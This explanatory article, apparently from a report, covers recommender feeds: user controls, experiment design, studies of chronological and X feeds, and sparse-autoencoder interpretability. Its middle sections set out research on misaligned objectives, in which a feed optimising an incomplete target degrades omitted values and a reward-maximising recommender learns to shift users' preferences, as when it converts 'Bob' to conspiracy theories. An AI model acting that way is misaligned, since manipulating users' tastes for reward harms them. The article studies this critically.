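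There are good reasons to let behaviour influence recommendations, though. Interests change, and people forget what they told an app a year ago. Someone who once excluded football may start following a World Cup and wonder why it never appears in their feed. Permanent exclusions could also narrow what people see about politics, a worry Liu and colleagues share with YouTube. Because topics overlap, a strict filter on disaster videos may also remove a local newspaper's flood warnings.

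Trattner would separate the kinds of request. "Show less" can adapt to later behaviour, while "pause for a month" and "exclude until further notice" shouldn't. He would also have platforms show how they interpreted a request, keep accounts the user deliberately follows, and explain what will replace the removed content. TikTok promises less, but it clearly states that its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely.

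The conflict is hardest to resolve when people watch something they have asked not to see. If a person recovering from an eating disorder excludes weight-loss videos and then watches one that the classifier missed, a ranking model would count the view as renewed interest, when it may be the lapse the person wanted to prevent. The platform should still follow the instruction, because the person gave it deliberately and the platform chose the video. A search for the subject is stronger evidence of a change of mind, since the user started it, but even then the platform could show search results without returning the subject to the feed.

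The European Commission has objected that viewing time outweighs TikTok's "not interested" button. Its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend that users' feedback have quick, direct and lasting effects, but the guidelines are voluntary. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain how users can influence their recommendations. By Trattner's description, the relevant articles give users no general right to a full reset.

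A platform can use its own logs to check whether users' requests keep working. If many people ask to see less of a subject and then ask again a week later, the effect of the first request probably didn't last. Counting repeat requests misses people who have given up asking, so the platform also has to measure how often the subject returned to their feeds.

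## Testing whether a change worked

Suppose a platform strengthens its "show less" setting in March, and by May 20% fewer people have to repeat a request. The setting may be working, or, if an election ended in April, there may be fewer political posts to complain about. To tell these explanations apart, the platform can give the new setting to a random half of its users and leave the rest on the old one. Both halves live through the same news, so any difference between them beyond chance comes from the setting.

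A careful test goes through these steps:

1. Before the test begins, the team writes down which outcome should change and by how much.
2. It assigns users at random to the old or the new version and compares the two groups.
3. After launch, it keeps a small holdout on the old version for months or years.
4. It checks whether the effect differs between countries, age groups, or light and heavy users.
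5. It compares its own results with measurements by outsiders.

Choosing the outcome measure before the test matters because platforms record hundreds of quantities. If a change does nothing and the team checks 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a false effect, the chance of at least one false effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so a team that picks its outcome afterwards can usually find an apparent success.

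Teams should also measure an outcome that the change doesn't move automatically. If a platform penalises posts that a nudity classifier flags, fewer people will say they saw nudity. That shows the penalty works, but not that the feed got better. Teams can also easily choose a measure that is too crude. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 Instagram experiment in which people who got recent changes were no less likely to report being bullied than people in the holdout, but the bullying they reported was less severe. A team that only counted victims would have concluded that the changes failed.

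### How long to run the test

An ordinary launch test would have misled the company in at least two cases. Facebook's group with fewer quality terms was more active after a month but less active after two years. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos reduced watch time by 0.5% after three weeks but increased it within three months. On Facebook, the terms against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to carry advertisements, mattered most. The long-run results come from books by the journalist Jeff Horwitz and the investor John Doerr, and Cunningham and colleagues don't give the size of either.

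Such a reversal could happen if, for example, clickbait made each user view 0.4% more posts from the first day but raised the share of users who quit each month from 1% to 1.05%.

| Time since the change | Total posts viewed, compared with the holdout |
|---|---|
| 1 month | +0.35% |
| 8 months | 0% |
| 24 months | −0.8% |

In the first month, only one extra user in 2,000 leaves, and the extra viewing by everyone else easily hides the loss.

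The analyst has to keep people who quit in the comparison, counting their views as zero. Comparing only users who are still active would show users shown clickbait viewing 0.4% more posts even after two years. A holdout also requires engineers to maintain the old version, and the users on it go without any real improvements.

Short tests can also understate the effect of a chronological feed. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed, and after ten days they were spending 3% less time on the site. Cunningham notes in an essay on ranking by engagement that time spent still appeared to be falling in a straight line when Facebook posted the analysis. The 2020 experiment found an average fall of 20% over three months. The two feeds weren't identical, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the first result couldn't have predicted the second. Twitter kept 1% of its users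 on a chronological feed from 2016, and a 2022 paper reported that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

### How many people a test needs

A small effect takes a large group to detect. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing an effect that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it will detect a real effect of size d four times out of five.

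| Effect (d) | People per group | Share of the old group that an average member of the new group would exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 58% |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 52% |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 50.4% |

According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had its "meaningful social interactions" formula with a holdout group that had gone six months without it, and found no difference in well-being. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey could reliably have detected an effect of about 0.018 standard deviations, so the formula probably didn't change the average viewer's well-being by more than that over the six months.

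Tests of narrower outcomes succeed more often. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being didn't measurably change. One platform at the workshop had found that it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but that making people happier in general was very hard.

Detecting a change in a rare event takes even bigger groups. In the clickbait example, a one-month test would need about 640,000 people in each group to detect the rise in quitting from 1% to 1.05%.

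Researchers need fewer people if they ask the same questions before and after the test, because they can then subtract much of the variation between individuals. If a person's two answers have a correlation of 0.8, detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 2,300 people instead of 6,300.

An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users. For example, diet videos are harmless to most viewers, but a feed full of them could hurt someone with an eating disorder. YouTube has worked on a change aimed at the 5% of users who saw the most unhealthy content, and an average across all users would have been the wrong way to measure its effect.

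Comparing effects between subgroups requires a larger sample than measuring an overall effect. To detect a difference of 0.05 in the effect between two halves of the users, a platform needs about 25,000 people in each group, four times as many as it needs to detect an overall effect of that size. The team should also name the subgroups in advance, because searching through 20 of them carries the same risk of false discoveries as searching through 20 outcomes.

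### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the best-known experiments on feeds and politics, run with Meta during the 2020 US election, which moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, but time spent fell by 20% and 10%, so the number of these posts people saw rose by less than the share did. If people scrolled at the same speed as before, the number rose by about 36% on Facebook (1.7 × 0.8) and 8% on Instagram (1.2 × 0.9).

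Cunningham reports that the political share of posts also grew, by 15% on Facebook and 5% on Instagram. Facebook users saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Despite these changes, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political knowledge, on how far apart people were on the issues, or on affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party and its supporters.

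Facebook changed the comparison group's feed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that Facebook made temporary emergency changes after the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and that the paper reporting the experiment didn't account for them. The algorithmic feed may therefore have contained less misinformation than usual, which would make the chronological feed look worse by comparison. Randomisation can't fix this, because the experiment compared the chronological feed with the feed Facebook ran at the time rather than the one it ran in an ordinary month.

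### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

A chronological feed replaces the whole ranking at once. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed only how posts expressing partisan animosity were ranked, and they did it without X's help. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's "For You" feed and sent it to a server, which returned the posts in a new order about three seconds later.

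In the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a language model on the server scored every political post for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for undemocratic practices or partisan violence, and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The system treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of participants' feeds before the intervention.

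The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, and 1,256 people completed the study. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random group. In the other, with 529, it took hostile posts from other participants' feeds and added those that agreed with the participant's politics. Both experiments began with three days of normal use, followed by seven days of the changed feed. Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in the first experiment and rose by 23% in the second.

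Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Change relative to the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, surveyed after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth, surveyed in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger in the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness in the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate the changes in warmth with about three years of growing hostility between American parties. This comparison describes the size of the effect, not how long it lasts. The final survey came the day after the experiment, and by then the effects on emotions were no longer significant.

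The margin of error is wide, and the increase of 2.1 degrees could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06. If the true increase were 2.1 degrees, a repeat of the same size would reach significance only about 56% of the time. The case for a real effect is stronger than that figure suggests because two separate experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few are likely to have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

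The study is less informative about how the change would affect engagement on a platform. It found no significant effect, but people who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and had 1.49 sessions a day, compared with 1.53. These differences could be due to chance. If they are real, the change reduced the repost rate by 38% and sessions by nearly 3%. For comparison, Meta reported a 0.030% gain in sessions as a success.

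### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to test X's ranking without the company's cooperation. They paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

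About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off. The effects are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
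| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on are statistically significant except the one on partisanship and polarization, while none of the effects of switching it off are. A small sample can't explain this difference, because the effects of switching off were measured in the larger group, with 3,759 participants who started on the algorithmic feed against 1,206 who started without it.

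Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Posts in the algorithmic feed were more likely to be conservative, 27% more likely to come from political activists and 58% less likely to come from news organisations. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists. In a smaller sample, the chronological feeds these people would have seen afterwards contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. By the same logic, someone who turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts it led them to.

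The asymmetry could also arise because people who choose a chronological feed react differently. They were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. The effects also seem to come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

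The follow explanation implies that switching an algorithm off for a few weeks won't show a platform what the algorithm has done to people. The platform would learn more by randomly assigning new users to different feeds before they have followed anyone.

### Why the results differ

The 2020 experiments switched an algorithm off for people who had used it, in most cases for years, and found no effect on their attitudes. Switching the algorithm off on X had no effect on attitudes either. Studies in which people left Facebook altogether did find political effects. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they already follow. In a 2018 study, leaving reduced polarization. In a 2020 study, it lowered reported net votes for Trump, though not by enough to meet the study's own significance threshold.

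The two studies on X altered the feed very differently, which may explain why affective polarization changed within a week in one and not within seven weeks in the other. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all hostile posts from view, while X's algorithm raised the share of political posts only from about 47% to 50%. Switching a whole algorithm on or off also changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. For instance, Facebook's chronological feed had more political content but less uncivil language.

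A platform testing whether its feed affects politics should also choose an outcome that can change during the test. People can change their minds about an investigation or a war more easily than about which party they belong to. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the Nature study's researchers works, suggests that party identity may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks. The platform should therefore not take unchanged party identity as proof that its feed has no political effect.

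### Comparing the results with an outside audit

Outsiders can check a company's results with their own definitions and data. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) reported on an audit of 715 American X users. A browser extension collected each person's algorithmic and chronological feeds, and a questionnaire measured their values, such as tolerance. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the values people reported, and this effect was stronger for Democrats.

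Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, said the cause was the heavy weight given to replies, which make up less than 7% of interactions. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, answered in August 2026 that the finding was out of date. He agreed that angry replies had been the largest cause, but said that in July X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends. He claimed that this change had cut such content by an order of magnitude. The Engadget reporter's feed did not seem to fit that claim, but one person's feed is too little evidence to test it.

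The researchers could test Bier's claim by running the same extension and questionnaire again. If the gap between the two feeds had shrunk to a tenth of its earlier size, the claim would hold up. An audit like this measures what the algorithm selects rather than how it affects people, so it complements a randomised test but can't replace one. It also lets outsiders notice changes like those Facebook made during the 2020 study.

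### What tests on viewers leave out

In all these experiments, the researchers changed what some people saw and then looked for changes in those people. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026), a commentary in the *HKS Misinformation Review*, argues that this method misses a second effect, because rankings also "teach the people who post what travels". As posters adapt, the supply of posts changes for everyone, including the control group.

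Small tests usually miss how writers respond to a change, because each writer loses too little of their audience to react. If a platform halves the reach of hostile posts for 1% of its users, someone who writes them loses about 0.5% of their views and has no reason to notice. After a full launch, they lose half and may well start writing something else.

A long holdout doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 10% of the posts people write are hostile, and a new formula doubles the share of hostile posts in the feed. Writers then learn that hostile posts get shown more, and eventually 15% of the posts they write are hostile.

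| | Hostile share in the old feed | Hostile share in the new feed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before launch | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Holdout after writers adapt | 15% | 30% | 15 points |

The figure for most users has risen 20 points, from 10% to 30%, but a comparison with the holdout group shows an effect of only 15 points. The change also raised the holdout group's figure by five points, which looks like a general trend. If those five points had worsened everyone's attitudes, the comparison would not detect it, because both groups would have been affected.

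Viewers influence one another in a similar way. Cunningham notes that a like or comment makes the site more rewarding for the person who receives it. A formula that reduces commenting in a test group therefore also makes the site less rewarding for friends outside the group. The experiments with chronological feeds measured only the effects on the people viewing those feeds.

Clementson's essay argues about what to measure and reports no new experiment. It starts with the mixed results of the Meta and X studies and explains how weak effects on viewers' beliefs could coexist with serious damage to the supply of information. The evidence that posters adapt comes from other sources and is mostly testimony. BuzzFeed, in its 2018 complaint to Facebook, and the Polish party, in its estimate of its own negativity, both described adapting in this way, but both had an interest in blaming the algorithm.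 Cunningham and colleagues also say that many publishers report being sensitive to ranking in ways that experiments on individuals don't capture.

The Wayfinder's *The Algorithm Is Your Asshole Boyfriend* (2026) is a first-hand account by a writer on disinformation who has just under 2,500 Instagram followers. She learned to edit video, used trending audio, asked AI systems for opening lines, and gave up evenings with her family to publish reactions quickly. But she refused to write clickbait headlines or post claims she couldn't support. After these changes, one of her videos got 788 views in over a week, when she normally got a few thousand. Her experience suggests that people may change the format and timing of their posts long before they change what they are willing to claim.

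The supply can also change when nobody changes their habits, because the feed rewards some posters more than others. Cunningham imagines honest publishers, who choose their most clickable true headline, and dishonest ones, who choose their most clickable headline whether or not it is true. Suppose each has ten possible headlines, three of them true, and truth is unrelated to clickability. The most clickable of the ten will be false 70% of the time. In those cases the dishonest publisher gets more clicks than an honest one with the same ten headlines, and otherwise the two tie. A feed that ranks by clicks will send more readers to the dishonest publisher, who can then afford to publish more.

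Researchers disagree about how much the effect on producers matters relative to the effect on viewers, and few studies have measured it directly. Munger, a political scientist who criticised the Meta studies, thinks the audience's influence on producers is by far the largest effect, but he bases this on his own model of supply and demand. In *Ranking for engagement* (2026), Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio model a feedback loop between what users do and what the ranking makes visible. In their model, giving likes and reshares a bigger boost amplifies misinformation. Models like these show that a feedback loop could have large effects, but researchers still need to measure those effects on a real platform.

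To test whether a change affects what people post, a platform could give a random group of authors less reach for hostile posts, across all their readers, and compare what they write over the next six months with what other authors write. Facebook's earlier experiments with extra likes and comments were a simple version of this, but the company used them to predict how much people would write, not what they would write about.

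A platform can also test a change on whole communities at once, so that posters and their audience are in the same group. Precise estimates are much harder to get this way. If a platform randomly assigns 20 countries, it has closer to 20 observations than to millions, because everyone in a country shares the same news and politicians.

Australia may soon provide a single test case. Hutchinson (2026) reported in September, in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, that the government was going ahead with a plan to make chronological feeds the default and algorithmic ones optional. If most Australians keep the default, people who post there will have a home audience that mostly uses chronological feeds, and researchers could compare their posts with posts from similar countries. The comparison would probably understate the effect, since Australians who also write for American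 or British readers would still benefit from writing posts that the algorithms there promote.

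## What remains unknown when nobody can read the model

Even a well-run experiment shows only how a recommender behaved with the users, posts and months it covered. A feed can pass its tests and still be getting worse. The metric it improves may have stopped tracking what the platform's operators care about, a small group of users may be getting something quite different from everyone else, or the feed may be scoring well because it has changed what people want.

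### When a good measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Comments on Facebook were a reasonable sign of a worthwhile conversation until the feed rewarded them and people began posting comments that contained only a full stop.

Choosing posts by an imperfect measure gives disappointing results even if nobody games it. One platform's predicted survey answers had a correlation of 0.2 with the real ones. If both follow a normal distribution, the 10% of posts with the highest predictions average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean in the prediction but only 0.35 in the real answers. For the top 0.1%, the figures are 3.37 and 0.67. Users like the stricter selection better, but the gap between the predicted and real answers is nearly twice as large.

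Pushing harder on a measure can also make people worse off. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when this must happen. In their model, a person is more satisfied the more there is of each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources prevent them all from increasing indefinitely. A designer gives a machine a target that covers only some of these attributes, and the machine maximizes that target.

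One of their examples is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100, so each further point of one attribute takes more from the others. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the target. Revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no attribute can fall below zero.

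| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Target | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Until the target reaches 10, a test would show the target and the total value rising together. After that, the total value falls as the target keeps rising, and the feed ends up worse than it started.

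Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles at some point, every attribute left out of the target ends up at its lowest possible value, because lowering an omitted attribute frees resources for something in the target.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which optimizing an incomplete target does unlimited harm. It concerns the set of feasible states of the world that give the person at least some level of satisfaction, u. Here, the set is compact, roughly, if going far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. If the set is compact for every u, optimizing any incomplete target eventually pushes satisfaction down to u or below, however low u is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set isn't compact for some u, at least one incomplete target doesn't have this effect. The sets are typically compact when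 each further unit of an attribute adds less satisfaction for the resources it uses. The result doesn't depend on which algorithm does the optimizing.

The theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* holds only if the machine pursues the same target to the limit and an attribute omitted from that target can get very bad. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, read the theorem as saying roughly that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists. The meta-review listed the result's relevance to current real-world settings as a concern. On a real feed, people who become miserable enough can leave, and a platform that counts returning users would notice. But the theorem is a fair warning about harms that don't drive anyone away, such as a gradual loss of trust in accurate news.

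One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in the target is a real gain. A platform could try this by rejecting any change that reduces diversity or well-being, but it would have to measure both, and well-being is the hardest of the four attributes to measure.

The other is to revise the target regularly. At each revision, the designers should choose the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. In the example, that value is 1 ÷ (2 × the attribute's level). It starts at 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for well-being, so the designers are right to begin with revenue. Once all four attributes reach 5, the values are equal and the designers should stop.

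This procedure guarantees improvement only if the machine changes the world slowly relative to the revisions and doesn't waste resources. If it could reduce diversity without gaining any revenue, the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. The designer also has to know how much people value each attribute at its present level. Because measuring well-being can require large samples, a platform may not learn this until long after the best moment to stop.

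*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects the choice of an AI system's target to economists' work on contracts, in which an employer can't fully observe what an employee does and so has to reward what it can measure.

### Two models that pass the same tests

Suppose a platform finds that its ranking model and a new version choose the same post for 99% of a billion daily impressions (an impression is one item shown once to one user). The two versions still choose different posts for ten million impressions a day.

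If 20 million people each see 50 posts a day, those ten million posts could be spread evenly, so that everyone gets one different post every two days, which hardly anyone would notice. The 99% figure would be the same if they were the entire feeds of 200,000 people, such as the speakers of a minority language.

An ordinary experiment could easily miss the second case. If the new model lowered the well-being of those 200,000 people by half a standard deviation and affected nobody else, the average would fall by 0.005 standard deviations. A platform would need about 630,000 people in each group to detect this reliably. If it knew whom to survey, 63 in each group would be enough.

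Models can give similar results on past data and differ later because they have learned different cues. Suppose some viewers like cooking videos, and nearly all the cooking videos they saw had piano music. One model may learn that these viewers like cooking, and another that they like piano music. Both rank the old videos in almost the same order. When someone starts making weight-loss videos with piano music, only the second model recommends them widely. Researchers call this underspecification, because the data and tests don't determine which model the training will produce. Adding more cooking videos with piano music to the data wouldn't change that.

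In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) give a small example of similar scores with different recommendations. They trained a simple recommender on the Amazon Fashion dataset and made two slightly different reconstructions of its item vectors. Given one product a user had rated and one the user hadn't, the two versions ranked the rated product higher 76.9% and 77.5% of the time. But across 20 users, their top-ten lists shared only 87.5% of their products.

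Alfasi and colleagues consider this close agreement. But both versions came from the same recommender, and two models trained separately could differ more. Twenty users are also too few to show whether the differences cluster in particular groups.

A platform can look for such clusters before launch by running both models on the same stored requests, without showing anyone the new results, and sorting the disagreements by language, country, age and subject. This takes far fewer resources than an experiment, but it finds only differences between the models. If both have learned to rely on piano music, their results will match and both will be wrong. Engineers could test the models on a cooking video without music, but only if they already suspected that the music mattered.

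### A feed that gains by changing its users

In the next example, a recommender chooses between two kinds of content for a user over ten sessions and earns a reward each time, based on how much the user engages. Content A earns 0.6 in every session, or 6.0 in all. Content B earns only 0.4 the first time, but it shifts the user's taste so that the nine later sessions earn 0.9 each:

0.4 + (9 × 0.9) = 8.5

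A model that predicts only the next response chooses A, while a model trained to maximize the total chooses B. This would be true even with only two sessions, where starting with B gives a total of 1.3 and starting with A gives 1.2. Training makes the model more likely to start with B because doing so leads to higher totals, so nobody has to instruct it to change the user.

The numbers don't measure whether the change is good for the user. B could be opera, which many people enjoy only after some practice, or conspiracy theories.

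Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A Markov decision process, the usual model of a system that learns from rewards, has a fixed rule for how much reward each action earns. In their version, the rule depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state.

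In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him some scores −100 and turns him into a believer, after which showing him more scores +100 each time. The total over three steps is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they happen will convert him. Bob originally wanted the system never to show him conspiracy theories, but as a believer he wants it always to show them, so no way of choosing his recommendations is best by both standards.

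They also prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible cognitive states and no way back from the second. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after changing the person than without changing them, then over a long enough period every optimal strategy changes the person. In the example with A and B, the average is 0.9 after the change and 0.6 without it.

The system's designers might try to avoid this by choosing more carefully which preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing and find a weakness in each.

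| Preferences by which the system judges its actions | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Can reward making users easier to satisfy |
| The user's at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so converting Bob counts as a success |
| The user's at the start | Can lock in early preferences, even ones the user would have outgrown |
| Those the user would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people do better than that, and can still lead to unwanted influence |
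| The user's at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | May leave doing nothing as the only option |
| The user's right now, ignoring the future | Can still favour clickbait |
| Those of one "correct" version of the user | Someone has to decide which version is correct |
| Those of every version the user could become, with none worse off than without the system | May leave doing nothing as the only option |

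Several of these rules depend on knowing how the person would have changed without the system. For a feed, "without the system" could mean a chronological feed, a random one, or no app at all, and each would give a different answer.

This work builds on earlier arguments. In 2020 Krueger and others argued for keeping systems myopic, meaning that they optimize only the immediate reward, which removes the incentive to influence users for later gain. In 2022 Carroll and others proposed estimating how much a recommender would shift people's preferences and penalizing shifts away from how those preferences would naturally develop. Both groups ran their experiments in simulation.

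### Whether real feeds do this

A sceptic can reply that most deployed ranking models predict only the next response, which is a strong objection to the claim that today's feeds are already planning to change their users. X's weighted sum, for instance, adds nothing to a post's score for what the user might enjoy next month. Reinforcement learning doesn't by itself change this, since OneRec-V2 uses it and its direct reward still comes from the response to each recommended video.

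But a short horizon doesn't prevent all harmful influence. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait earns a high reward now but makes users lose trust in later recommendations. A system that optimizes for only the next step chooses clickbait every time, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. They report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A platform that shortens the horizon to keep its feed from changing people's tastes may therefore get more clickbait.

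A myopic ranking model can also be part of a system that isn't myopic. If a company tests two versions for six months and keeps the one that brings more people back, a version that happens to make users' tastes easier to satisfy has an advantage, even though its model predicts only the next click. Carroll and colleagues note that it's often hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Some platforms also look further ahead on purpose, as Meta did when it used people's stated intention to return.

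The evidence that recommenders learn to influence people is still mostly theoretical. The examples about Bob and clickbait show that a system could be rewarded for influencing people, but Carroll and colleagues leave tests with real human data to future work. The simulations show what a recommender can learn if users change in the way the researchers programmed or estimated.

In a 2023 experiment on X, people who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists, so a feed can have a lasting effect on what people choose to see. But the algorithm may have promoted those activists simply because their posts had high predicted engagement at the time, so the experiment doesn't show that it promoted them for the engagement they would bring later.

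A platform could test the explanation by training one version of its recommender on the reward from a single session and another on the reward from ten, then randomly assigning users to one or the other. After several months, it could show both groups the same randomly chosen items and compare their responses. If the groups now liked different things, the longer horizon would be the cause. The platform would still have to decide whether the new tastes were better or worse.

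### Sparse autoencoders

Engineers could avoid much of this guesswork if they could see what a model had learned. This is hard because a single number in a model's internal state typically contributes to many concepts, and each concept is spread over many numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts mixed together in the model's internal state. It converts that state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and reconstructs the state from the list. Because it can use only a few nonzero entries at a time, each entry often represents one recognisable thing, such as films by a certain director. Such an entry is called a feature.

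In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) used this method to steer film recommendations. Their data came from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and covered 160,776 users and 40,857 films. They treated ratings of four or higher as likes and ignored lower ratings.

The researchers first trained ordinary recommenders. One of these, ELSA, compresses the list of films a user liked into 1,024 numbers, then expands those numbers into a score for every film. The researchers then inserted a sparse autoencoder between the two steps. It learned only from the users' compressed profiles, with no information about what the films were.

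To find out what each feature stood for, they compared the films that activated it with tags that MovieLens users had written, such as "love story" or "David Lynch". They could then raise a feature in a user's profile:

New profile = (1 − α) × old profile + α × chosen feature

With α at 0.15, the chosen feature makes up 15% of the new profile and the user's own tastes make up the rest.

One user had watched 33 films, and the unmodified recommender suggested classic Hollywood films, musicals and film noir. Raising the "David Lynch" feature added *Mulholland Drive*, and raising the children's films feature added *Toy Story*. Raising the "love story" feature added *Titanic*, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*, which suited the user's existing tastes.

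The autoencoder didn't damage the recommendations much. With 32 active features per user, ELSA kept 95% of its original recall, a measure of how many films held back from the model appear in its top 20 recommendations. After the researchers changed how they trained the autoencoder, this rose to 97%.

To test steering on many users, Spišák and colleagues found the tag that stood out most in each user's held-back films and raised the matching feature. With α at 0.1, ELSA recommended more films with that tag, and the recommendations stayed relevant. The same approach failed completely on MultVAE, a deeper model, because many tags were matched to the same few features. A different way of matching tags to features partly fixed the problem, but the results were still worse than ELSA's.

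These tests steered people towards films they were already known to like. Someone trying to get out of a rabbit hole needs a change that works against their past behaviour. Spišák and colleagues say their method extends easily to lowering features, but they didn't report a test of this.

Alfasi and colleagues tested it on Amazon Fashion. Their autoencoder had 50 features, six of which responded to women's products. Increasing these six by half raised the share of women's products in 50 users' recommendations from 53% to 54%, and halving them lowered it to 52%. Each change is about half a product in a list of 50, so a user who had asked for fewer women's products would barely have noticed. Halving the features did reduce lingerie and increase jeans, as one would expect, so they probably mean roughly what their labels suggest.

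### From a film model to a production feed

In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, Vančura and Alves (2026) describe ELSA as "production-grade" and adapt it for retrieval. Their assessment isn't independent, since both worked on the film study and Vančura works for Recombee, a company that sells recommendation software. They trained ELSA to produce sparse profiles from the start and made the profiles ten times smaller without losing accuracy. The active entries also sorted items into readable groups. A platform might therefore be able to build a readable retrieval model instead of decoding an existing one.

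The model behind a feed like X's is much harder to read than ELSA. ELSA ignores the order in which someone watched films and gives each film one score, while X's model works from a sequence of actions and estimates dozens of separate responses. A social feed also receives new posts every second, while a film catalogue changes slowly. Each time the platform retrained its model, it would have to check that the features still meant the same things. X has also removed its hand-engineered features, so there are fewer named inputs to help with the labelling.

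Researchers have tried the method on models closer to those in large feeds:

- Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied it to three types of recommender on four public datasets, and human experts largely agreed with the meanings it assigned. Spišák and colleagues consider an earlier version of this work too optimistic about how widely the method applies.
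- *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) examines a transformer that works from users' histories, as X's ranking model does. It replaces the state of one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checks how much the recommendations suffer.
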